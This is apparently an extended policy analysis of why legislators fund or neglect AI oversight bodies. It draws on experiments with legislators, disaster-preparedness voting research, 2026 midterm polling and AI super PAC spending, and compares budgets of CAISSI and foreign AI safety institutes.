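| Consumer finance, 2010 | Yes, families who lost homes | Regulators put the banks' soundness first | Mixed | Little |
| Data breaches | Many people, but few provable losses | No | Mixed | Little |

AI's victims could be easy to identify, like those of drugs, or hard to identify, like those of data breaches, depending on what goes wrong. Parents whose child came to harm after using a chatbot are as visible as the bereaved mother who wrote to Roosevelt about the elixir, but people who lose money to a criminal may never learn that an AI system helped him. The elixir would also be a poor comparison for a very large AI accident, because the FDA could retrieve nearly all of the poison from shops and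 homes, while nobody can retrieve a model's weights once thieves have copied them widely.

Of the four cases, nuclear power and offshore oil most resemble AI in the conflict between promoting an industry and regulating it. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose job is to help American business. The conflict is less serious than it was at the Minerals Management Service, because CAISI's testing is voluntary, it collects no revenue from developers, and it can't block their models. The conflict would become more serious if Congress gave CAISI the power to block models and left it in Commerce. The nuclear case suggests that officials who want faster AI development might support a separate regulator if they thought customers and voters would trust it more.

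Like auditing, AI has a few large firms whose expertise the government finds hard to match. But foreign rivalry makes AI more like nuclear power. Senators had no such rivalry to worry about when they voted to punish auditors in 2002, which may be one reason no senator voted against the audit law.

AI also lacks the compulsory approval that gave drug companies a reason to pay for more reviewers. A developer can release a model whether or not CAISI has tested it, so a shortage of testers has little effect on the developer. If Congress required approval before release, developers would probably start lobbying for a bigger oversight body and for review deadlines. Deadlines would be harder to set for AI than for drugs, because developers keep changing their models and experts still disagree about which tests would show that a model is safe. A drug stays the same after its trials, and reviewers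 broadly agree on what a good trial looks like.

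## Experiments and surveys with legislators

The histories of other regulators show what legislators did after a disaster, but not what they would have done without one. Experiments can measure the effect of smaller events, such as receiving a message. If researchers choose at random which legislators receive the message, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the message. However, researchers can rarely randomise anything bigger than an email or a meeting request, and the responses they measure are usually small too.

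### Emails about AI to state legislators

The main experiment on AI policy took place in late 2021, about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some offices got a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the think tank. The emails also varied in whether they stressed technological competition or ethics, and they invited legislators to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar, or attended it.

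Emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 per cent over the control email, and emails with stories raised it by 34 per cent. Schiff and Schiff concluded that stories were as effective as expert information, which surprised them because AI is so technical. Legislators engaged equally with the economic and ethical messages.

These are relative increases, so they can sound larger than they are. If 5 per cent of the control group had engaged (an invented figure), a 34 per cent increase would bring that to 6.7 per cent, or 17 more offices for every thousand emails. The control email is also a weak comparison because it described a think tank. The increases may be due more to the other emails' more interesting topic than to their stories and facts.

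Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more. A later account of the experiment, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), calls this a dilemma, since the legislatures with the least access to information arguably need it most. Legislators in states that had not yet passed a law on AI also engaged more, so inexperience alone did not make them indifferent.

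Getting any attention from a legislature is an achievement. Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, according to testimony by Noveck (2025), or over 400 a day for each member. Committee staffs are about 40 per cent smaller than in 1980. But a click on a link shows only that an office gave the subject a few minutes, and the experiment did not track whether legislators later sponsored or voted for anything.

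### Do legislators follow their constituents once they know what they think?

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson tested whether knowing constituents' opinions changes how legislators vote on public spending. New Mexico's legislature held a special session on the governor's spending proposals in the summer of 2008. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely to vote in line with their constituents than the legislators who weren't sent results.

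Legislators talk to each other, so some in the control group may have heard the results from colleagues. Coppock (2015), in *Information Spillovers*, tried to account for this and estimated that the total effect was about twice as large as first reported. He then found a coding error that had treated all legislators as equally similar in ideology. In his correction, Coppock (2016) withdrew the claim that the information had spread. Butler and Nickerson's original comparison still stands, but it comes from one small legislature in one short session.

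District polls can only change the vote of a legislator who was wrong or unsure about what the district wanted. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 American politicians about their constituents' views on nine issues and found that many were wrong. In 2014, state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for much of the error. Broockman and Skovron suggested that politicians were hearing disproportionately from Republican citizens, who had become especially likely to contact them.

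Jean-Benoit Pilet and colleagues found the same bias in 2023 among most of the 866 representatives they interviewed in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland. In 2024, Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira found that unelected elites, including lobbyists, civil servants and journalists, also misjudged public opinion, but in no consistent ideological direction. These elites tended to think that the public agreed with them.

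The explanations have different implications for AI. Officials who think voters are more conservative than they are may underestimate support for regulating developers. If officials project their own views, sceptics of regulation will underestimate support and enthusiasts will overestimate it. None of these studies asked about AI. They all rely on polls to measure public opinion, and polls can overstate support for a proposal that nobody has yet campaigned against. A politician whose estimate is lower than the poll result may be anticipating such a campaign.

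Correcting officials' mistakes about public opinion is harder than the New Mexico result suggests. In two experiments published in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to look up their constituents' opinions on an online dashboard. Only 11 per cent did so, and they judged public opinion no more accurately afterwards. The New Mexico legislators may have paid more attention because their information concerned a vote they were about to cast. If so, a district poll on AI would be most useful in the week of a committee vote.

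Campaigners have tried something similar with AI. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, which wants stricter rules for technology companies, published polls from the districts of Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who had just released the Great American AI Act. *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) claimed that a wide majority in both districts opposed weakening protections against catastrophic AI risks. The group had an interest in the result, and publishing the polls could embarrass the two members as well as inform them. The members later split up their draft, but Democrats' objections to its preemption clause are enough to explain that.

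### Donors and meetings

Theories of regulation suggest that donors have more influence than ordinary voters, but how much more is hard to measure. People give money to legislators who agree with them, and legislators like to meet people who agree with them, so donors would get more meetings even if money made no difference.

Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes a randomized experiment with CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. CREDO sought meetings with 191 House members of one party who had not co-sponsored the bill to ban it. In each district, it had recruited around a dozen CREDO members who had given money to political campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of congressional offices that the people coming were donors, and told the other offices only that they were constituents.

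Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the visitors were donors. In an early version of the study, quoted by the Las Vegas Sun, a member of Congress or chief of staff met the group in 12.5 per cent of offices that knew about the donations and 2.4 per cent of those that did not. These percentages appear to represent about 8 offices out of 64 and 3 out of 127, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

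The visitors were not especially rich or well connected. In a summary for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that big donors probably get access far more easily. But CREDO had never mentioned donations in its invitations before, so an office may have taken the mention as a sign that CREDO cared more about this bill than about its usual causes.

The experiment measured access to meetings rather than effects on votes. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, argues that access has little value in itself but lets groups influence how bills are drafted and amended. This could matter a lot for AI, because an office without its own expert has little basis for questioning what a visitor says. Transformer reports that company-sponsored briefings fill this gap in expertise. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million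 on lobbying, while Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million, though Meta and Google also lobby on many other issues.

CREDO was asking for more regulation, so the experiment does not show that donors' access always helps industry. Supporters of AI oversight who donate to campaigns could presumably use that access too.

### What officials tell surveyors about AI

The larger of two surveys on AI, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covered 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent. Among Republicans it rose from 43 to 68 per cent, and among Democrats from 75 to 84.

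ChatGPT's release between the two waves is the obvious explanation, but Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out others. The officials also wouldn't be the ones regulating AI developers. Most thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any decisions about AI in the next few years, and more than half didn't feel informed enough to make one.

The survey also covered fifteen specific policies, and each official saw five. Seventy-two per cent favoured regulation to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, but none of the fifteen policies involved funding a body to enforce such regulation. Officials supported some expensive policies, with 76 per cent in favour of retraining workers, but 58 per cent opposed a universal basic income. The survey didn't state what any policy would cost, so it can't show how support would change with cost.

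*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, is more relevant to the question of capacity. They surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, as a follow-up to the email experiment, and published the results in 2026. They wrote to 7,355 legislators and got 129 replies, a response rate of about 2 per cent. Republicans made up 65 per cent of the sample, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators. The respondents were probably also more interested in AI than their colleagues.

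Ninety-six per cent of these legislators supported the "careful management" of AI, which is hard to oppose. Sixty-five per cent thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Agreement fell as the proposals became more specific. Only 45 per cent would support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI.

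But the parties gave similar support to funding AI research and development, so Republicans who opposed more government expertise did not necessarily oppose spending on AI.

Respondents answered both surveys before the AI incidents of 2026 and before developers had become big political donors. The 31-point gap may have narrowed since then, as Republicans in Congress have sponsored a statute for CAISSI, or it may have widened as the parties took clearer positions.

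### Briefing lawmakers

Campaign groups also try to persuade legislators in person. ControlAI, a British group that wants binding rules for the most powerful AI systems, reported that it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, and that very few were up to date on the subject. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding regulation.

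Anyone can check the list of supporters, but ControlAI's explanation of why they signed comes from an interested party. The group chose whom to approach and benefits from appearing successful. Without a comparison group, it also can't rule out that some signatories were already worried about AI before they agreed to a meeting. A fairer test would brief parliamentarians in random order and compare those already briefed with those still waiting.

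In Britain, a legislator's signature on a statement is particularly unlikely to lead to funding, because only ministers can propose new public spending in the House of Commons. A backbencher who signs cannot follow up with a bill that funds a regulator. Signatures can still help by showing a minister that a proposal would have support.

### Why agreement is a long way from money

Officials can tell a surveyor that the government should regulate AI without giving anything up, but if they vote to fund an oversight body, they have to take the money from something else, raise a tax or charge the developers.

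People who want different things can also agree on a general statement. Jacobson and colleagues describe an example from Illinois, where legislators of both parties passed a law in 2019 requiring employers to tell applicants when they use AI to analyse video interviews. The bill left its House committee without debate or witnesses. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. It included no means of enforcement, and a group of Republicans voted against it. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial passed unanimously only after its sponsor dropped a requirement that companies show the software was free from bias.

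Legislators may sincerely support regulation and still refuse to fund an oversight body. Some who told surveyors that AI needs rules will have meant only minor requirements, such as a notice on a website.

### An experiment on willingness to fund oversight

A better survey would randomly assign state legislators to one of four questions. The sum of $5 million is only an example.

| Question to the legislator | What agreeing would take from the legislator |
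|---|---|
| Should the state regulate AI developers? | Nothing |
| Should the state spend $5 million a year on a team to test AI models? | Nothing specific |
| Should it do so by cutting a programme that you ranked among your priorities? | A favoured programme |
| Should it do so by charging AI developers a fee? | Possibly the developers' goodwill |

All the legislators would first rank several existing programmes, so that the question could propose cutting one they cared about. If 70 per cent favoured regulation and 60 per cent favoured the testing team, but only 25 per cent would cut a priority to pay for it, most of the apparent support would disappear once legislators faced a trade-off. If support rose back to 55 per cent when a fee funded the team, that would be a strong argument for fee funding.

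The survey would need many more replies than Jacobson and colleagues got. With 129 legislators split four ways, it could reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more between two groups. With 800, it could detect differences as small as about 14 points, but getting 800 replies would take a response rate of 11 per cent.

Even this survey would record only what legislators say, so a second stage should ask them to act. An advocacy group that already wants more money for CAISSI could choose House offices at random, then ask half to sign a letter praising the centre's work and the other half to co-sponsor an amendment moving $20 million to it from elsewhere in the same spending bill. House members who want to add money to a spending bill usually have to find an offsetting cut anyway. Kalla and Broockman's study shows that a group can randomise its ordinary lobbying without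 deceiving anyone.

Subtracting the number of co-sponsors from the number of signatures would fairly directly measure how many members support oversight only when it is free. Researchers could then check whether the co-sponsors voted for the money and asked for it again the following year. Members would probably discuss the requests, as Coppock worried New Mexico's legislators had, so it would be safer to assign each state's whole delegation to the same request.

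Researchers would learn little from either stage about the few officials who matter most. Obernolte would count as willing to pay, but his bill left committee without the money he wanted. The House subcommittee that writes the Commerce Department's budget is too small for a statistical test, so researchers would have to interview its members about what they would cut and compare their answers with the bills they write.

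## Polls, elections and campaign money

An official who funds oversight of AI developers is mostly paying to prevent accidents, so it matters to her whether voters reward prevention. Nobody has tested this with AI. The best evidence comes from natural disasters, because the United States keeps county records of both votes and disaster spending.

### Relief wins votes, preparedness doesn't

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief, such as payments to farmers who lost their crops, but not for preparedness, such as flood barriers and training for firefighters. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, while disasters caused $16.5 billion of damage.

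Healy and Malhotra followed each county through the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, which removes permanent differences between counties. They also allowed for the national mood at each election, the damage in each county and the party's previous vote there. In simplified form, they estimated that

V = 0.454 × ln(1 + R) − 0.136 × ln(1 + P) + other factors

where V is the percentage of the vote that the president's party wins in a county, and R and P are relief and preparedness spending per person over the three years before the election. If relief rises from $1 to $10 per person, the party gains 0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2), or about 0.77 points. That is roughly $27,000 for each extra vote. The estimate for preparedness is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its margin of error rules out a reward anywhere near as large as the one for relief.

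Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage. In their data, spending 1 per cent more on preparedness over two four-year election cycles, an extra $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105 per cent. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved $49.4 million, or about $7.37 for each extra dollar. To include savings in later cycles, they assumed that the protection wears out by 6 per cent a year and discounted future savings by 4 per cent a year. Together these divide the value by about 1.47 each cycle, so the total is 7.37/1.47 + 7.37/1.47² + …, or about $15.

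The standard error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The next project a government funds may also do less good than the average past one, because governments presumably start with the most urgent. Even $3 would be a good return, but the government's spending on preparedness fell relative to relief, from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election.

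Voters ignored this good investment even when a project began and ended within one presidential term, so the reason doesn't seem to be just that benefits arrive after the president who funded the project has left. Larger projects did no better with voters than small ones. The clearest pattern was that voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. This fits Mayhew's argument that politicians get credit for particularised benefits. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data can't show whether voters would reward preparedness money paid that way.

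An AI oversight body doesn't give money directly to voters. If the pattern of voters rewarding direct payments holds for AI, an official might win votes by compensating the victims of an AI accident, but probably not by hiring investigators afterwards, and would be even less likely to win them by hiring testers beforehand.

A famous disaster can change this for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 64 per cent of California voters approved a measure that included $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. It passed easily even in Los Angeles County, which would get little of the money. In New Orleans, 30 per cent of residents in late 2006 put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters there called flood protection their top concern. The two questions differ, which exaggerates the fall, but the wording probably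 doesn't explain all of it.

### Do voters dislike prevention or just not hear about it?

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short replied in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024) that election returns can't show what voters want, because voters might value prevention but never learn which politician funded it.

In two national surveys of Americans, one of them with 2,932 adults, a large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant higher taxes, less relief or cuts to other programmes. Respondents also preferred hypothetical candidates who had worked on prevention to those who had worked on relief. Many brought up prevention before the survey mentioned it, which suggests that they weren't just trying to please the researchers.

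Respondents to surveys of this kind may still give answers that make them look good, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures. Only one measure had a suitable poll before the vote, and the result closely matched that poll.

Bechtel and Mannino asked people in 2021 to divide $100 million between disaster preparation and relief, and the median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparation. According to Route Fifty's summary of the study, *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), people opposed preparedness because they lacked information about its advantages, not because they had never lived through a disaster.

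I think these findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest.

The survey described what each candidate had done. In a real election, voters usually have to find this out for themselves, and the news rarely covers a flood barrier that worked. Voters can therefore strongly favor prevention and still give no credit to the politicians responsible for it.

This matters to officials because they can reduce voters' ignorance. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for preparedness and involved local businesses and community leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats' vote share shifted 1.9 points more in their favour in the participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways.

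Officials may not publicise their work on prevention, however, if they think voters don't care about it. Gilens and colleagues cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes this won't publicise her prevention work, so voters won't reward her for it, and that will seem to confirm her belief.

### Most voters want AI regulation, but few vote on it

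Support for regulating AI is broad. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. In February and March 2026, 65 per cent said that the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8 per cent that it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026). Those who said "too little" included 77 per cent of Democrats, 53 per cent of Republicans and even 43 per cent of people with a very positive view of AI.

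Later polls had similar results. In September 2026, nearly two-thirds of voters wanted government regulation of AI, according to Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*. In October, most voters told Reuters/Ipsos that neither Congress nor the Trump administration was taking the risks of AI seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

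None of these questions mentions a testing centre, its budget or what the government would cut to pay for it. Some also combine different worries. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) pairs protecting workers with keeping AI under human control in its summary of the AP-NORC poll. A retraining programme would address the first concern without giving anyone access to a developer's models. People also seem unsure who should regulate AI. When the Annenberg pollsters asked whether the federal government or the states should lead, a third didn't know.

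Ipsos found in 2026 that more than 60 per cent of people in both parties supported AI regulation, but when it asked an open question about what was on people's minds, AI did not come near the top. Alec Tyson, the lead pollster, said in an interview that an issue needs to be a powerful concern to break through, and that "we're just not seeing that at the national level with AI yet" (techyes, *Ai midterm elections data centers jobs*, 2026).

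Voters seemed to care more about AI by the November 2026 midterm elections. In the exit poll, 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Two-thirds expected AI to do more harm than good to society, according to NDTV Profit (2026).

A voter can call any number of issues a major factor, so 56 per cent doesn't necessarily mean high salience. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) notes that data centres were not the most crucial issue. In the AP Voter Poll, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important problem and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. That leaves about three in ten for all other issues, including immigration, health care and AI.

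### Data centres are not AI oversight

The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run models. People object to data centres for reasons that have little to do with model safety. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) lists candidates' complaints about electricity costs, land, water and a lack of jobs.

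An August 2026 survey asked 1,000 adults to explain their views in their own words. Sixty-five per cent opposed data centres in their communities, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey.

| Reason for concern about data centres | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Environment, including water | 28% |
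| Noise, appearance and quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the 13 per cent who distrusted AI or its industry gave a reason close to oversight, and some of them may have been thinking of jobs or misinformation. Nobody knows how many of the 56 per cent in the exit poll were thinking about developers' conduct. If a fifth were, to use a hypothetical figure, oversight would have been a crucial or major factor for about 11 per cent of voters, which is still a lot of people.

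CBS News found that voters who expect AI to do more harm than good are also more likely to oppose a local data centre. A politician could use anger about electricity bills to build support for regulating developers, but blocking a data centre would address that anger much more directly. Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026, and none of those measures required anyone able to test an AI model.

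### What the campaign groups spent

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in the midterms. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which launched a few months later, wants stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit, on the condition that the money not go to elections.

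| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, as of early November 2026 | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| Winners | 10 (59%) | 41 (85%), with two races uncalled |

These figures come from NDTV Profit, and other totals are lower. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports, based on Federal Election Commission records, that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals probably differ because they cover different spending. For example, a count of congressional seats would leave out the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the race for governor of Florida.

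The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District in June 2026. Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, lost the race. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of the filings gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million.

The industry's money didn't elect an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores's loss might still convince an ambitious state legislator that writing an AI law ends careers. He lost despite $15 million in support, so legislators who expect Public First to protect them have reason to worry. The race also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only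 named Democratic donor, said he would not give again.

After the primaries, the networks became much more cautious. By 29 October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. The main exception was South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although the state is heavily Republican. NDTV Profit puts the spending on Graham at just over $4.1 million, while Stan puts it at $4.8 million.

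### Did voters punish opponents of oversight?

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". If this means that voters punished candidates for opposing oversight, it goes well beyond the evidence. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, wrote that anger over data centres contributed to Democratic victories, which is plausible.

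Democrats did well almost everywhere in 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. CBS News (2026) attributes the swing to the economy and calls the election a referendum on President Trump. WHYY's *Democrats won back support from 5 key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026) reports that about seven in ten voters under 30 backed Democrats for the House, after splitting roughly evenly between the parties in 2024.

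In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either Public First or Leading the Future lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been punishing opposition to oversight, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. The numbers are small, but a candidate's party seems to have mattered more than which side of the AI industry supported her.

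The August survey offers better evidence that data centres hurt Republicans. Among people of similar party, ideology and demographics, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic. However, many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so some voters may have come to oppose them because they already liked a Democratic candidate. CBS News also found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their area but still voted Republican.

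Win rates are even less informative. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 per cent chance. It should expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future had 41 winners. These odds are invented, but the group put much of its general-election money into safe seats.

The groups' losses are also easy to misread. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted crypto and AI super PACs together and found that they had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races. But more than $64 million of this was crypto money in the Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI super PACs.

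Crypto and AI groups spent money in the primaries for 88 seats and got the result they wanted in 80, according to White's *Election results*. Those 80 were 91 per cent of the seats but received only 72 per cent of the money, presumably because the groups spent most where the outcome was in doubt.

Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, unseated a Republican in a competitive House district with help from Public First. His win is the strongest evidence for the view that voters rewarded support for oversight, but nobody can know how he would have done without the law, the money or the national swing.

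A fair test would compare candidates of the same party in similar districts. If Republicans who opposed stronger oversight lost six points compared with 2024, and similar Republicans who supported it lost five, their position on oversight could explain at most about one point. Researchers would also need to know whether voters had heard of the candidates' positions. Few candidates had cast a separate recorded vote on funding an AI oversight body, so voters had little to reward or punish.

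### Why losing money can still frighten officials

Leading the Future lost its biggest general-election bet but still had just over $20 million when the cycle ended. Sledge describes a model that AI groups took from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. A group builds a very large fund, gives money to allies in both parties and punishes some candidates who oppose it. The group cares more about the effect on other legislators watching than about the few it attacks.

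Consider a House member who would gain 0.3 points in her chance of re-election by supporting a strong oversight bill. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an industry group will attack her for it, and that an attack would reduce her chance by 10 points. Her expected loss is 0.5 points, so she keeps quiet and the group doesn't have to spend anything on her. (All these numbers are invented.)

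If the midterms persuade her that an attack would take away only 4 points, her expected loss falls to 0.2 and she supports the bill. A group's losses therefore weaken its threat, as White argues about Fairshake, whose influence in Congress depends largely on lawmakers' fear of it. But even a candidate who survives an attack may have to spend months raising money to reply. If she would give up another 4 points to avoid that, her expected loss rises to 0.4 and she keeps quiet again.

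Each supporter of a bill is less likely to be attacked when the bill has more supporters. A group with enough money for five campaigns could attack half of a bill's supporters if there are ten, but only one in forty if there are two hundred. The threat should therefore be strongest against the first few legislators to support a bill, and party leaders could reduce it by recruiting many co-sponsors before announcing the bill.

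The threat also works best on issues voters ignore, because the member then gains little by defying it. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told reporters that on AI, members would now fear voters much more than the industry's money. He wants this to be true, and it may be true of data centres. It is less likely to be true of CAISSI's budget, which few voters will hear about.

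Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, so opponents of regulation can block one by scaring 41 senators out of supporting it. The group's donations may also get it meetings, since donors seem to get better access to legislators. But the candidates it supports don't always agree with it. Byron Donalds, whom it supported in Florida, came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders oppose.

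Public First complicates these incentives because it can threaten opponents of regulation and help defend supporters. A member facing rich networks on both sides may decide it is safest to support a popular but weak bill, which gives neither side much reason to attack her.

Deterrence is hard to measure because its main effect is inaction, such as a bill that nobody introduces, which doesn't show up in election returns. Researchers could check whether willingness to sponsor AI bills fell more after Bores lost in June 2026 among members who faced competitive primaries than among retiring members, who had no campaign to fear.

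## Budget records of AI oversight bodies

Budgets are better evidence of what officials will pay for than polls or speeches are. But governments publicise different kinds of figures for AI oversight. A minister can announce a sum years before anyone spends it, and a committee of the US Congress can authorise a sum that appropriators never provide. The figures also cover different periods, such as one year or five.

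| Body | Sum | Kind of sum | Staff | Legal basis | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISSI | Up to $10 million | Appropriated for fiscal 2026 | Under a third of Britain's | No statute of its own | Yearly appropriation, plus a loan |
| Britain: AI Security Institute | £60 million | Planned for 2026/27 | Over 100 technical staff | No statute of its own | Science department's research budget |
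| European Union: AI Office | €46.5 million | Announced at the start, period unclear | Over 125 in 2025 | Commission decision and the AI Act | EU budget |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Announced in 2024, for five years | Relies partly on outside researchers | No statute of its own | Federal budget |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute | S$50 million | Announced in 2022 for a wider research centre | Based at a university | No statute of its own | Government research funds |

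The British figure comes from research plans to 2029/30 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in October 2025 (DSIT, 2025). The department warned that its figures were a guide and might not match its actual spending. The last three sums in the table are older and less reliable because they come from initial announcements.

Confusing yearly and multi-year sums can change the ranking. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared totals when it argued in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (September 2024) that the United States had announced less money than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore. Canada's C$50 million over five years is C$10 million a year, or roughly US$7 million, which is less than the American centre gets. The group conceded that the United States would rank in the middle on a yearly basis.

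The group also had to assume that the EU's initial sum covered five years. That would give the AI Office €9.3 million a year, or about €74,000 for each of its 125 staff if it spent nothing on testing models. The European Commission presumably pays many of these staff from its ordinary payroll, so the announced sum probably understates the office's cost.

### The US centre since 2023

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 by administrative decision, without a vote in Congress. The Center for AI Policy's *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* (2024) points out that the department could change the institute's work or abolish it in the same way.

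The institute's duties grew in October 2024, when a national security memorandum made it the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. The memorandum directed it to test at least two frontier models within 180 days, advise developers on how to run their own tests, establish benchmarks, and report its findings to the president's national security adviser. Its budget did not grow with these duties. FedScoop reports that it received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026.

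That sum did not change either time the Trump administration renamed the centre. H.R. 9363, the bill to put the centre into law, would give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

The centre lost much of its independence in 2026. In April the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Transformer reports that he was removed partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, without explanation. The centre stopped publishing evaluations in June, and Congress began asking about the halt in August.

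Burns's successor, Chris Fall, has resigned, and the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since also served as the centre's acting director. According to ABC News, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

None of this shows up in the centre's appropriation. Outside researchers could read the evaluations that the $10 million paid for in late 2024, but not those it paid for in late 2026. Anyone who uses budgets to measure an oversight body's capacity should therefore also check who runs it and what it publishes.

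Transformer reports that the centre also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, on top of its appropriation. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies pay for new technology, and brings the centre's funding to about $15 million this year. It is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff because it runs out after two years.

### Five sums for one centre

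Officials and journalists have given several figures for the centre's budget. Most of them are proposals.

| Sum | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriated |
| $10 million | Spread over two years | Borrowed from another federal fund |
| $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | Requested by the administration |
| $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Authorisation approved in committee, not yet law |
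| $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Authorisation in a discussion draft |

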